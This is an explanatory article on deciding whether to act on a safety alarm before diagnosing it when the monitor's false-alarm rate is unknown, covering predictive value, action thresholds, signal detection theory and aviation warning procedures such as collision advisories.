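# Responding to safety alarms before diagnosis when the false-alarm rate is unknown

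## Alarms, errors and why the false-alarm rate is often unknown

A safety alarm is a signal from a monitoring system that a dangerous condition may exist and that someone or something should respond. Smoke detectors, heart monitors, pressure sensors in chemical plants and, more recently, software that checks AI systems for dangerous behaviour all sometimes raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Whoever receives an alarm can act at once, which may cause needless disruption, or check first, which may let the harm grow. The choice is harder when nobody knows how often the monitor is wrong.

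An airliner's collision avoidance system interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates from their replies when another aircraft will come closest. In the common version of the system, a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") sounds 20 to 48 seconds before that moment, depending on altitude, and a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", sounds 15 to 35 seconds before it. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for operators, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the aircraft must start to climb or descend within 5 seconds of a resolution advisory. The FAA also acknowledges there that a malfunction or a tracking error can, in rare cases, produce a resolution advisory when there is no threat, and that the crew may not have time to check whether the threat is real. Pilots who spend ten seconds searching the sky may learn that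 the advisory was false, but if the threat is real, they may use up much of the time they have to avoid a collision.

### Four outcomes and two fractions

A monitor can sound or stay silent, and the danger can be present or absent, so there are four possible outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the danger is present and a false alarm if it is absent. Silence is a miss if the danger is present and correct if it is absent. Most of the usual measures of a monitor's quality come from a two-by-two table of the counts of each outcome.

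CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, fills the table with real counts. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began to issue twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States. If each forecast of a tornado counts as an alarm, his record looks like this:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
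| Silence | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct silences) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley claimed that his tornado forecasts were 95.6% to 98.6% accurate, depending on time and district. The table roughly supports his claim, since 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, but 72 of his 100 tornado alarms were false. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% accurate.

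The false-alarm rate is the probability that the monitor alarms in a case or period without the danger. Finley raised 72 alarms over 2,752 tornado-free cases, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. The predictive value is the probability that the danger is present when the alarm has sounded. Finley's was only 28%. Someone who has just heard an alarm needs the predictive value, and a low false-alarm rate is reassuring only if they also know how common the danger is.

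A made-up monitor shows why. Suppose it sounds on 9 of every 10 dangerous cases and on 2 of every 100 safe ones.

| Dangerous cases | Safe cases | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, and only the rarity of the danger differs. For alarms in the bottom row to be right half the time, the number of false alarms would have to fall from 200 to 9, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,100. In symbols, let *p* be the share of cases that are dangerous, *h* the hit rate (the share of dangerous cases on which the monitor sounds) and *f* the false-alarm rate. The predictive value is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*), so when *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber hits unless *f* is tiny too. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm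 Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made this argument about devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Crashes are so rare that even a sensitive detector with few false alarms per mile would usually be wrong when it sounded.

When a danger is rare, a warning system's silences are usually correct even if it misses many of the dangerous events. Finley missed 23 of 51 tornadoes, yet 99% of his "no tornado" forecasts were correct. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, note that as a danger becomes rarer, alarms become less likely to be correct while silences become more likely to be. They also suggest that operators can learn from experience roughly how often an alarm is correct, but can't observe the hit rate or the false-alarm rate.

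The term "false alarm rate" has been used for more than one quantity. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three in four warnings were not followed by a tornado. That figure is one minus the predictive value, and weather researchers now call it the false alarm *ratio*. A corrigendum, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), makes this correction to its authors' earlier work. It also reports that 10 of 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. A reader who sees a "false-alarm rate" of 76% should check what the number of false alarms was divided by.

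People also disagree about which alarms to count as false. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. If the system works as designed but the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, it is a nuisance alert. For example, an aircraft climbing fast towards its assigned altitude, 1,000 feet below another aircraft, can set off a resolution advisory in the higher one even though the climbing crew is about to level off. The aircraft really are converging, but nobody needs to act. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which deals with conflict alerts in air traffic control, counts such nuisance alerts as false alarms. Analysts using these different definitions could therefore publish very different false-alarm rates for the same equipment.

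### Why nobody may know the rate

Because real emergencies are rare, the predictive value is harder to estimate than the false-alarm rate. Suppose a plant's monitor has sounded in 20 of 1,000 shifts and has missed few dangers, if any. Its false-alarm rate then cannot be much more than 2%, whatever set off the alarms. If investigators look into all 20 alarms and find that one was real, the best estimate of the predictive value is 5%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Operators who complain that they do not know the false-alarm rate often lack the predictive value instead.

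Most alarms are never properly investigated. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco over 31 days and counted 2,558,760. Trained nurse scientists judged 12,671 of them, about one in 200, and found 88.8% false. Each judgement required evidence other than the alarm itself. For example, the judges accepted an alarm for asystole, a heart that has stopped beating, as true only if arterial pressure had dropped to near zero at the same moment or the patient's record showed a cardiac arrest at that time. Some true alarms also did not need treatment. Of 168 true episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% ended too soon to warrant it.

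Even that effort covered only six kinds of heart-rhythm alarm. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, which looks back on the same data, reports that the share of true alarms ranged from 3.3% for one kind of slow rhythm to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation. A nurse who applied the overall figure of 11% to every alarm would trust some far too much and dismiss others far too readily. Because the team judged only alarms, their work gives a predictive value but doesn't show how many dangerous events set off no alarm.

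When alarms are investigated only if someone suspects an error, the sample is skewed, because the more convincing a false alarm is, the less likely anyone is to report it. For example, the FAA asks crews to report any resolution advisory that looks wrong to them. But it also describes a rare fault in which the equipment tracks its own aircraft as the threat, and warns that pilots may obey the resulting advisory without knowing that it came from a failure.

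Protective action can also remove the evidence that an alarm was true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure holds. An auditor who later compares predictions with outcomes sees a "high risk" patient to whom nothing happened, and concludes that the model overestimates risk. Similarly, when a pilot climbs in response to a collision alarm and no collision follows, the outcome doesn't show whether the threat was real. Recorded flight tracks can partly settle the question, but only with an assumption about what the other crew would have done. An organisation that always acts before diagnosis will therefore tend to undercount its true alarms unless it looks for evidence other than the outcome.

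Testing an alarm before it is used may not reveal how often it will err in practice. *From Algorithm to Bedside* argues that testing a model on data from the same source as its training data almost always overstates how well it will do elsewhere. Its example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked it at one large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

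A monitor's error rate in use also seems to depend on the rules staff follow when handling its alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated the common hospital practice of muting further alerts for a while after one sounds. With muting, the model's ability to separate patients with sepsis from those without fell to 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probably because early false alarms silenced later, useful ones. The result comes from a single regional health system, and recalibration to local data would probably have improved the model.

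Finally, the record goes out of date as patients, equipment and working habits change, and the monitor may change too. The FAA expects the newest generation of collision avoidance equipment to issue fewer resolution advisories than the old one for the same protection, so a tally from the old equipment no longer describes the new. Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, points out that tracking such drift directly requires knowing the true outcomes, which hospitals may not readily have. Regulators encourage tracking it but don't specify a method.

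### Detection, protective action and diagnosis

Responding to a possible danger involves three tasks. Detection is noticing the signal, and diagnosis is finding its cause. Protective action, such as climbing, shutting a valve or pausing a machine, limits harm whatever the cause turns out to be, so it can come before diagnosis. Repair usually has to wait for diagnosis because a mechanic has to know what is broken.

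Left to themselves, people seem to try to understand an alarm before acting on it. In *Alarm information in fault diagnosis*, Stanton (1991) used interviews, questionnaires and observation to identify six stages in how operators handle alarms: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. Manzey and colleagues describe a choice between complying with an alarm, ignoring it and cross-checking it against other information. Operators cross-check only to find out whether the danger is real, which is less than a full diagnosis but still takes time away from other work. Sometimes there is no other information to check, as in their examples of a smoke detector in a distant room and a cockpit warning of ice.

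An organisation can use a response rule to set in advance what to do first when a given alarm sounds. These rules take four forms.

An act-first rule requires protective action before anyone knows what caused the alarm. When a fire alarm rings in an office, everybody leaves before the fire service looks for a fire. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* observes, but false alarms cause little inconvenience and the true ones save lives.

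A verify-first rule requires someone to confirm the alarm before taking protective action. A security company follows one if it phones the householder before it calls the police. The FAA takes the same approach to the traffic advisory, telling pilots to look for the other aircraft and not to leave their assigned path because of the advisory alone.

A graded response starts with a minor, reversible step and escalates as the evidence or the severity grows. A bank that suspects fraud may hold a single payment and text the customer, then block the card if the customer says they didn't make the payment. Cockpit alerts can escalate in the same way, from a traffic advisory to a resolution advisory. FAA guidance also grades the alerts themselves. A "warning" calls for an immediate response, a "caution" calls for a less urgent one, and an "advisory" may call for none.

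In an automatic response, the machine takes the protective action itself. A household circuit breaker cuts the current before anybody has found the fault, so the order is the same as under an act-first rule. Some autopilots can fly a resolution advisory, and the FAA notes that they may react sooner than a pilot does, though with a gentler manoeuvre. Automation removes the human delay, but also the chance for a person to notice that the alarm is absurd. Engineers use the term "spurious trip" for an automatic shutdown set off by a false alarm.

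### Reversible and irreversible action

The choice of rule for an alarm depends partly on the action threshold, the predictive value above which acting first causes smaller losses, on average, than checking first. It also depends on whether the protective action is reversible, meaning that operators can restore the earlier state soon and with little loss once they learn that the alarm was false. A pilot who climbed in response to a false alarm can descend again. A warehouse manager can shut off sprinklers set off by a false alarm, but the stock will already be wet.

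Reversibility is a matter of degree, and a reversible step can become irreversible over time. If a circuit breaker cuts power to a freezer, the food will be fine after ten minutes but spoiled after a fortnight's holiday. Reversible steps can also do harm. The FAA asks pilots to manoeuvre no more than the resolution advisory requires, because a violent manoeuvre can injure people on board or create a conflict with a third aircraft. Checking first can be irreversible too, because the crew can't recover the seconds it spends looking.

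The choice of action also affects whether anyone can find out later if the alarm was true. If a pipe may be leaking, closing a valve keeps the pipe and its contents available for an inspector to examine. Flushing the line may remove the hazard just as well, but it also removes the evidence.

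## What decision theory says about acting first

The threshold for acting comes from comparing the average loss from acting when nothing is wrong with the average loss from checking while a real fault gets worse.

### Deriving the action threshold

Let *v* be the alarm's predictive value, *c* the loss from acting needlessly, and *L* the extra loss if a real fault waits for checking. Assume for now that a real fault would need the protective action anyway, and that checking is free and always accurate.

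Acting first then wastes *c* if the alarm is false and nothing if it is true, an average loss of (1 − *v*)*c*. Checking first loses *L* if the alarm is true and nothing if it is false, an average loss of *vL*. Acting first is cheaper when (1 − *v*)*c* < *vL*, which rearranges to

*v* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 10% if delay is nine times as bad as needless action, and 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad. Only the ratio matters, so the harm can be measured in money, hours or injuries, as long as the same unit is used for both mistakes.

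Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *c* gives the formula above.

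Weather forecasters use a rule that looks different but gives the same threshold. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) explains it with Aesop's fable. When six villagers run to the hillside, they lose an hour's work each, worth $60 in total, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%, even though as many as 90% of his cries might then be false. The forecasters divide by the whole $600 loss, whereas *L* counts only the $540 that the village loses beyond the cost of responding, and 60/(60 + 540) is also 10%.

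### Relaxing the assumptions

Even a real fault may not need the protective action. An engineer who diagnoses a pressure fault, for example, may find a way to repair it without shutting down the plant. If acting first wastes an amount *a* on true alarms, the threshold rises to *c*/(*c* + *L* − *a*). This hardly matters when *L* is a thousand times *c*. But if *L* is only twice *c*, and a shutdown wastes as much on true alarms as on false ones (*a* = *c*), the threshold rises from 33% to 50%.

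The action may also fail. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) extends the medical rule to treatments that sometimes don't work. In the simplest case, if prompt action prevents the extra loss *L* with probability *s*, *sL* replaces *L* in the rule. When the threshold is low, it roughly doubles for an action that works half the time.

Checking usually takes resources. If it uses an amount *k* that acting first would not, the threshold falls to (*c* − *k*)/(*c* + *L*). If engineers would investigate after acting anyway, both options include *k* and it cancels out.

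If checking an alarm also causes some loss, it can be reasonable to ignore some alarms. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. For alarms, let *D* be the extra loss if nobody ever responds to a real fault. Checking is better than ignoring when *v* exceeds *k*/(*D* − *L*). With *c* = 1, *L* = 1,000, *D* = 10,000 and *k* = 0.1, operators should ignore alarms with a predictive value below about 0.001%, check those between 0.001% and 0.09%, and act first on the rest. Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often when an alarm was as likely to be true as false, because their uncertainty is greatest there. With the values above, operators should act first on such an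 alarm, because its predictive value of 50% is far above the 0.09% threshold.

A check can also be wrong. Teaching slides from UCSF, a medical school in San Francisco, include a test's errors in the lower threshold, so the threshold for testing at all is higher when the test is less accurate. If a check wrongly clears 5% of real faults, the average loss from checking a true alarm in the last example rises from 1,000 to 1,450, since nobody responds to the faults it clears. Operators with a poor check therefore have more reason to act first. If they have no check, as with a smoke detector in a distant room, they must choose between acting and ignoring, and *D* replaces *L*.

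Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice. Only 7% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms in the San Francisco intensive-care study warranted treatment. An analyst could either count only those as true alarms and use the full loss from an untreated episode, or count all the true alarms and multiply the loss by 7%. Applying the 7% to both the count and the loss would make the alarm look about fourteen times less important than it is.

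### How the loss grows during a check

*L* depends on how long checking takes. Suppose needless action does 1 unit of harm and a real fault does 100 units a minute. If the harm accumulates steadily, *L* is 100 times the number of minutes spent checking. If it compounds, like a fire that spreads faster as it grows, *L* rises much more steeply. The last two columns use a rate of harm that starts at 100 units a minute and grows continuously by 20% a minute.

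| Length of check | *L*, steady harm | Action threshold | *L*, compounding harm | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 | 0.99% | 111 | 0.90% |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 0.10% | 3,195 | 0.03% |
| 30 minutes | 3,000 | 0.03% | 201,214 | 0.0005% |

Whether the harm compounds makes little difference to the threshold for a one-minute check, but changes it by a factor of about 67 for a half-hour check. The compounding formula comes from quickest change detection, the mathematics of detecting a change in a stream of readings as soon as possible. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that when each further moment of delay does more harm than the last, the best detector raises the alarm earlier than it would if harm grew at a steady rate. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) suggests that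 a compounding penalty may suit healthcare and power grids, where the effects of delay can multiply.

Harm can also arrive all at once. A pilot with 20 seconds to avoid a collision may lose nothing by looking for 2 seconds, but looking for 15 may leave too little time to avoid it. In such cases *L* is close to zero until the spare time runs out and very large afterwards, so a check with a strict time limit may be fine where an open-ended one would be reckless.

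### A worked example

Suppose a fault is present on 1 day in 10,000 and the monitor detects it 95% of the time. If needless action carries a loss of 1 and delay on a real fault carries a loss of 1,000, acting first is better when the probability of a fault exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Over 10,000 days the monitor raises an average of 0.95 true alarms. Checking first loses an average of 950 on these, regardless of the number of false alarms, while acting first loses 1 on each false alarm.

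| False-alarm rate per day | Predictive value | Loss from acting first, per 10,000 days | Loss from checking first, per 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 10 | 950 |
| 1% | 0.94% | 100 | 950 |
| 5% | 0.19% | 500 | 950 |
| 10% | 0.095% | 1,000 | 950 |

Acting first is the better rule when the false-alarm rate is below about 9.5%. This threshold equals *phL*/((1 − *p*)*c*), where *p* is the share of days with danger and *h* is the hit rate. For operators who know only that the rate is between 0.1% and 10%, acting first is therefore better across almost the whole range, even though at least nine in ten alarms are false throughout it.

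The two possible errors also differ in size. Over 10,000 days, operators who act first lose 50 more than those who check first if the false-alarm rate is 10%, but operators who check first lose 940 more than those who act first if the rate is 0.1%.

### When the false-alarm rate is unknown

Suppose an operator thinks that false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 10% are equally likely, and the alarm sounds. The probability that the alarm is real is 0.19%. Averaging the two predictive values, 8.7% and 0.095%, gives 4.4%, which is too high.

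Giving the two predictive values equal weight is a mistake because the alarm is itself evidence about the monitor's false-alarm rate. A monitor with a 10% rate sounds about 91 times as often as one with the lower rate, so hearing an alarm raises the probability that the rate is 10% from 50% to about 99%. Weighting the predictive values by the updated probabilities gives a 0.19% chance that the alarm is real.

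A quicker way to get the same answer, 0.19%, is to put the average of the two false-alarm rates, 5.05%, into the formula for the predictive value. For a single alarm, this average is the only part of the operator's prior (the probabilities they gave each rate beforehand) that matters, provided they know the other quantities. They should act exactly as if they were certain that the rate was 5.05%.

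In this example, both 4.4% and 0.19% are above the threshold of 0.1%, so the mistake does no harm. If *L* were 100, the threshold would be about 1%, and someone who averaged the predictive values would act first when they should have checked.

In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a paper on how organisations detect early signs of failure, Paté-Cornell recommends this kind of reasoning for cases without a large statistical record, where operators may object that any prior is a guess. Operators usually know more about the false-alarm rate than they think, because a long silence is evidence that the rate is low. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 9.5% would stay silent for 30 days in a row only about 5% of the time, and for 100 days about once in 20,000 tries. If a monitor had been quiet for months before it sounded, its false-alarm rate is very probably low enough to justify acting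 first, unless someone has recently changed the equipment or the conditions around it.

### Minimax regret

An operator who would rather not use a prior can use minimax regret instead. The regret of a choice is the difference between its loss and the loss from the best choice the operator could have made knowing the truth. The operator picks the option whose worst possible regret is smallest.

The worst regret from acting first is *c*, when the alarm is false, and the worst regret from checking first is *L*, when it is true. The rule is therefore to act first whenever *c* is less than *L*. If operators may randomise, they minimise their worst expected regret by acting first on a share *L*/(*c* + *L*) of alarms, which is 99.9% in the worked example.

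Minimax regret does not use any evidence about the monitor. If *c* is 1 and *L* is 2, operators following it would act first even on alarms that they know to be false 999 times in 1,000, although the action threshold for those values is a 33% chance that the alarm is real.

A milder version applies minimax regret only to the unknown false-alarm rate and keeps the other numbers. The choice it leads to can depend on when the operator does the calculation. In the worked example with *L* = 100 and a false-alarm rate between 0.1% and 10%, the operator first compares the two rules over 10,000 days, before any alarm has sounded. Checking first loses 95, while acting first loses between 10 and 1,000. The worst regret is 85 for checking and 905 for acting, so the operator plans to check. When an alarm sounds, the operator recalculates the regrets for that alarm alone. The worst regret is now 7.8 for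 checking and 0.9 for acting, so the operator acts.

An operator with a prior over the false-alarm rate avoids this problem, because the average rate leads to the same decision before and after the alarm. An organisation that writes its response rules in advance has good reason to want this consistency. Minimax regret is easiest to defend when delay does far more harm than needless action, but the threshold for acting is then so low that minimax regret and the prior usually lead to the same decision.

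### Learning from repeated alarms

As a monitor keeps sounding, its record gradually outweighs the operator's prior for the false-alarm rate. A Beta distribution makes this update easy to calculate. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works like having already recorded *a* false alarms and *b* silent days, with an average false-alarm rate of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The operator updates it by adding new false alarms to *a* and new silent days to *b*.

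Suppose an operator starts with a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has an average of 5%. One false alarm in the next 60 days would lower the average to 2/80, or 2.5%, while 15 would raise it to 16/80, or 20%. At the costs in the worked example, the operator should act first on the next alarm if the average is 2.5% and check first if it is 20%.

Putting a prior directly on the predictive value is riskier. Someone who initially treated every predictive value from 0 to 100% as equally likely would need about 1,000 false alarms in a row before their average estimate fell to 0.1%. They would learn this slowly because they had ignored what they already knew about how rare the danger is.

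For a single alarm, only the average of the prior matters. Over many alarms its spread matters too, because learning the true rate might change the rule. In the worked example, an operator who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 10% should begin by acting first. Learning that the rate is 10% would save 50 over 10,000 days, and learning that it is 0.1% would save nothing, so the information is worth 25 on average. If *L* were 100, the operator would begin by checking first and expect to lose 95. Learning the rate would then be worth about 42, nearly half of that expected loss.

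Counting alarms doesn't show how common the danger is, so someone also has to investigate a sample of them. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, the predictive value is about 0.095% when the danger is present on 1 day in 10,000 and 0.94% when it is present on 1 day in 1,000. These values fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Investigators could check 300 alarms, find nothing, and still not be sure that the lower frequency was correct, since all 300 would be false about 6% of the time even at the higher frequency. With one alarm about every ten days, a single site would also need eight years to collect that many. Operators can collect them faster by pooling records from many sites, if the sites are similar.

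### Where to set the monitor

So far we have treated the monitor's sensitivity as fixed, but its designer can usually adjust it. Signal detection theory describes the resulting trade-off between missed problems and false alarms. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate it with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease associated with high pressure inside the eye. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 30 could come from either. A doctor who lowers the cutoff for a positive result catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. Only evidence that separates the two groups more clearly can reduce both kinds of error at once.

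A graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff is called an ROC curve. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best point on it, which depends on how common the condition is and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. For the choice between acting first and checking first, it comes down to

(1 − *p*)/*p* × *c*/*L*.

To justify acting, the evidence must be at least this many times more likely when the danger is present than when it is absent. In the worked example, the number is 9,999 × 1/1,000, or about 10. An alarm that sounds on 95% of dangerous days and 9.5% of safe ones is ten times more likely to sound on a dangerous day, which is why the decision changes at a false-alarm rate of about 9.5%.

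The best cutoff can change greatly with the base rate. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers chose cutoffs for screening donated blood. Clinics later used the same cutoffs to diagnose people in groups with infection rates from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If costs stayed the same, a reading at the best cutoff would be about 3,000 times as likely in an infected person as in an uninfected one for the group with the lowest rate, and about equally likely in both for the group with the highest.

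People who have to choose their own cutoff may choose very different ones. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find cracks in them. Some technicians reported almost no false cracks, while others reported cracks in nearly all the sound specimens. The technicians also varied in skill, but Swets and colleagues conclude that nobody controlled their cutoffs. A response rule fixed in advance would make operators more consistent, but a badly chosen rule could lead them all to make the same mistake.

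A designer can set more than one cutoff. When a monitor stays silent, nobody checks, so a miss usually does more harm than a delay. It can therefore make sense to trigger a check on weak evidence and protective action only on strong evidence. Swets and colleagues suggest matching a series of cutoffs to a series of graded actions.

Many monitors take readings continuously, and their designers have to decide how long to let evidence build up. A standard method called CUSUM keeps a running score. Each reading raises the score if it looks more like danger and lowers it if it looks more like normal operation, but the score never falls below zero. The monitor sounds an alarm when the score reaches a limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a tutorial, defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, and shows that the limit needs to grow only with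 the logarithm of the factor by which that rate is cut. A tenfold cut in false alarms raises the limit by about 2.3. If each reading after the danger begins adds 0.5 to the score on average, the higher limit delays the alarm by about five readings. Those extra readings serve as a check, and they are worth waiting for if the harm done in the meantime is less than the harm from the false alarms they prevent.

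Designers have to decide which delay to minimise, because no single method is fastest for every moment when the danger might begin. The statistician Gary Lorden was the first to treat this as a worst-case problem, in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of his work. Under his criterion, the best method is the one with the shortest worst-case average delay among those that keep false alarms far enough apart. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) extends the idea to cases where the designer doesn't know exactly how readings behave before or after the change. The monitor must keep to the false-alarm limit under every possibility the designer has listed. This directly addresses an unknown false-alarm rate, but the guarantee fails if real readings behave in a way not on the list.

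### Lost credibility and limited capacity

False alarms can also change how people respond to later alarms. In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté-Cornell (1986) modeled this by making the response to an alert depend on people's memory of earlier ones. Her later paper uses the example of a smoke alarm, which people may switch off if it is too sensitive, but which leaves them too little time to react if it isn't sensitive enough.

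Roulston and Smith calculated the best probability threshold for issuing warnings, assuming that people comply less as forecasters lower the threshold. They varied the strength of this cry-wolf effect. In the standard analysis, if protection costs 1% of the loss it prevents, forecasters should warn at a probability of 1%. When forecasts of every probability were about equally common and people were mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold rose to about 30%, and using it cut average costs by more than half.

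People who were very intolerant of false alarms responded only to near-certain warnings, so the gain shrank to less than 5% when high-probability forecasts were rare. Many safety alarms concern rare dangers, so raising the threshold may not help. Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curve for convenience and say that the real relationship is poorly understood.

Someone deciding how to respond to a single alarm can count lost credibility as part of the harm of acting needlessly. They should include only the credibility lost by acting, because the false alarm itself has already done part of the damage. If each needless action in the worked example causes a further loss of 1 through weaker responses later, the threshold doubles to about 0.2% and the tolerable false-alarm rate halves to about 4.75%. An operator who gives equal weight to rates of 0.1% and 10% should now check first, because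 their average, 5.05%, is above that limit.

Responding to an alarm also has a greater downside when capacity is limited. If thirty alarms sound in a shift and the crew can respond to ten, each response takes time from another alarm. The crew should start with the alarms where an hour of work prevents the most expected loss, which may not be the ones most likely to be true. Responding can also burden people outside the crew. Swets and colleagues note that one aircraft circling a busy airport after a wind-shear alarm can put extra strain on air traffic control for several hours.

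*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) treats an automated monitor and its operator as two detectors, with the operator checking what the monitor flags. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the monitor the best balance of hits and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods show that this setting doesn't give the best results for the two together, and that designers can improve those results a lot by accounting for the operator's workload.

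### Can a large enough loss justify responding to anything?

As *L* grows, the action threshold falls towards zero. If the possible loss is large enough, it seems operators should act first on every alarm, however unreliable the monitor. Critics can reasonably take this as a sign that the formula is flawed.

One reply is that even when the possible loss is large, deciding whether to act first requires a base rate. Swets and colleagues give the example of inspecting aircraft wings for cracks. Cracks are so rare that even a moderate or strict cutoff tends to produce an unworkable number of false alarms, although weighing lives against dollars seems to call for a very lenient one. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) similarly argue from signal detection theory that, when errors would be harmful, scientists need information about base rates to decide how much evidence to require.

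This reply works only if the loss is finite and somebody can estimate the probability. A critic can always imagine a loss large enough to outweigh any particular base rate. A more useful reply is that *L* is only the extra loss from waiting, which may be a small part of the total loss. Suppose a disaster would cost 10 million, but a ten-minute check has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of delaying the response until it is too late to prevent the disaster. *L* is then 100. Even a severe disaster can have a small *L* if it develops slowly enough to leave time for a check.

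Needless action can also be catastrophic, as a nuclear launch on a false warning would be. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) studied how the United States might respond to a warning of nuclear attack, from launching under attack to launching only after impact. They point out that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is. If a needless launch were as bad as the extra loss from waiting during a real attack, the threshold for launching would be a 50% probability that the attack was real, however bad both were.

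The objection is partly right about cheap actions. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, which would catch 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. It would produce 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. If opening a bag cost $5, opening every flagged bag would be worthwhile if a missed bomb cost more than $25 million. If evacuating a terminal cost $1 million, doing so for every flagged bag would be worthwhile only if a missed bomb cost more than $5 trillion. Even with so many false alarms, the detector could therefore justify opening bags but not evacuating terminals.

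Estimates of *L* therefore deserve as much scrutiny as estimates of the false-alarm rate. In the worked example, raising *L* from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the tolerable false-alarm rate from 9.5% to 95%, so anyone free to choose *L* can justify almost any rule. Paté-Cornell accepts that settling the trade-off between false alarms and misses requires a value judgement. But she also asks how quickly a situation deteriorates once a problem starts and how long a response takes, and engineers can often measure both.

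## Aviation rules that require action first

Regulators and manufacturers have already weighed the risk of acting on a false alarm against the risk of not acting on a real one, and have written down what airline crews should do first. Crews therefore do not work out an action threshold when a warning sounds. The table gives the usual rules for six airliner warnings. The rules for the last five vary in detail between manufacturers and airlines.

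| Warning and trigger | First action | Time allowed | Exceptions | When diagnosis begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisory: closest approach to another aircraft is typically 15 to 35 seconds away | Climb, descend or level off as shown | 5 seconds to begin, or 2.5 if the advisory strengthens or reverses | The manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft, or a stall, windshear or terrain warning sounds. US guidance adds certain sight of the other aircraft | After "Clear of conflict" |
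| "Pull up": the aircraft is about to hit the ground | Full thrust, wings level, nose up | None | Daylight, with the terrain clearly in sight | At a safe height |
| Stall warning: the wings are close to losing lift | Nose down | None | A separate procedure at lift-off on some aircraft | After recovery |
| Cabin-altitude warning: the cabin air is as thin as at about 10,000 feet | Oxygen masks on | None | None | Once the masks are on |
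| Smoke from an unknown source | Masks on if needed, then turn towards the nearest suitable airport | No fixed limit | The crew quickly finds the source and puts it out | During the diversion |
| Engine fire warning on take-off | Stop before decision speed, continue after it | The crew must begin to stop by decision speed | After decision speed, stop only if the aircraft cannot fly | Once stopped, or at a safe height |

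### How a collision advisory is produced

The usual collision avoidance equipment is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by their closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on, each at 450 knots, close by a quarter of a nautical mile every second. If they are at about the same height, above 20,000 feet, the traffic advisory sounds when they are 12 miles apart, or 48 seconds from meeting. The resolution advisory follows at 8.75 miles, or 35 seconds.

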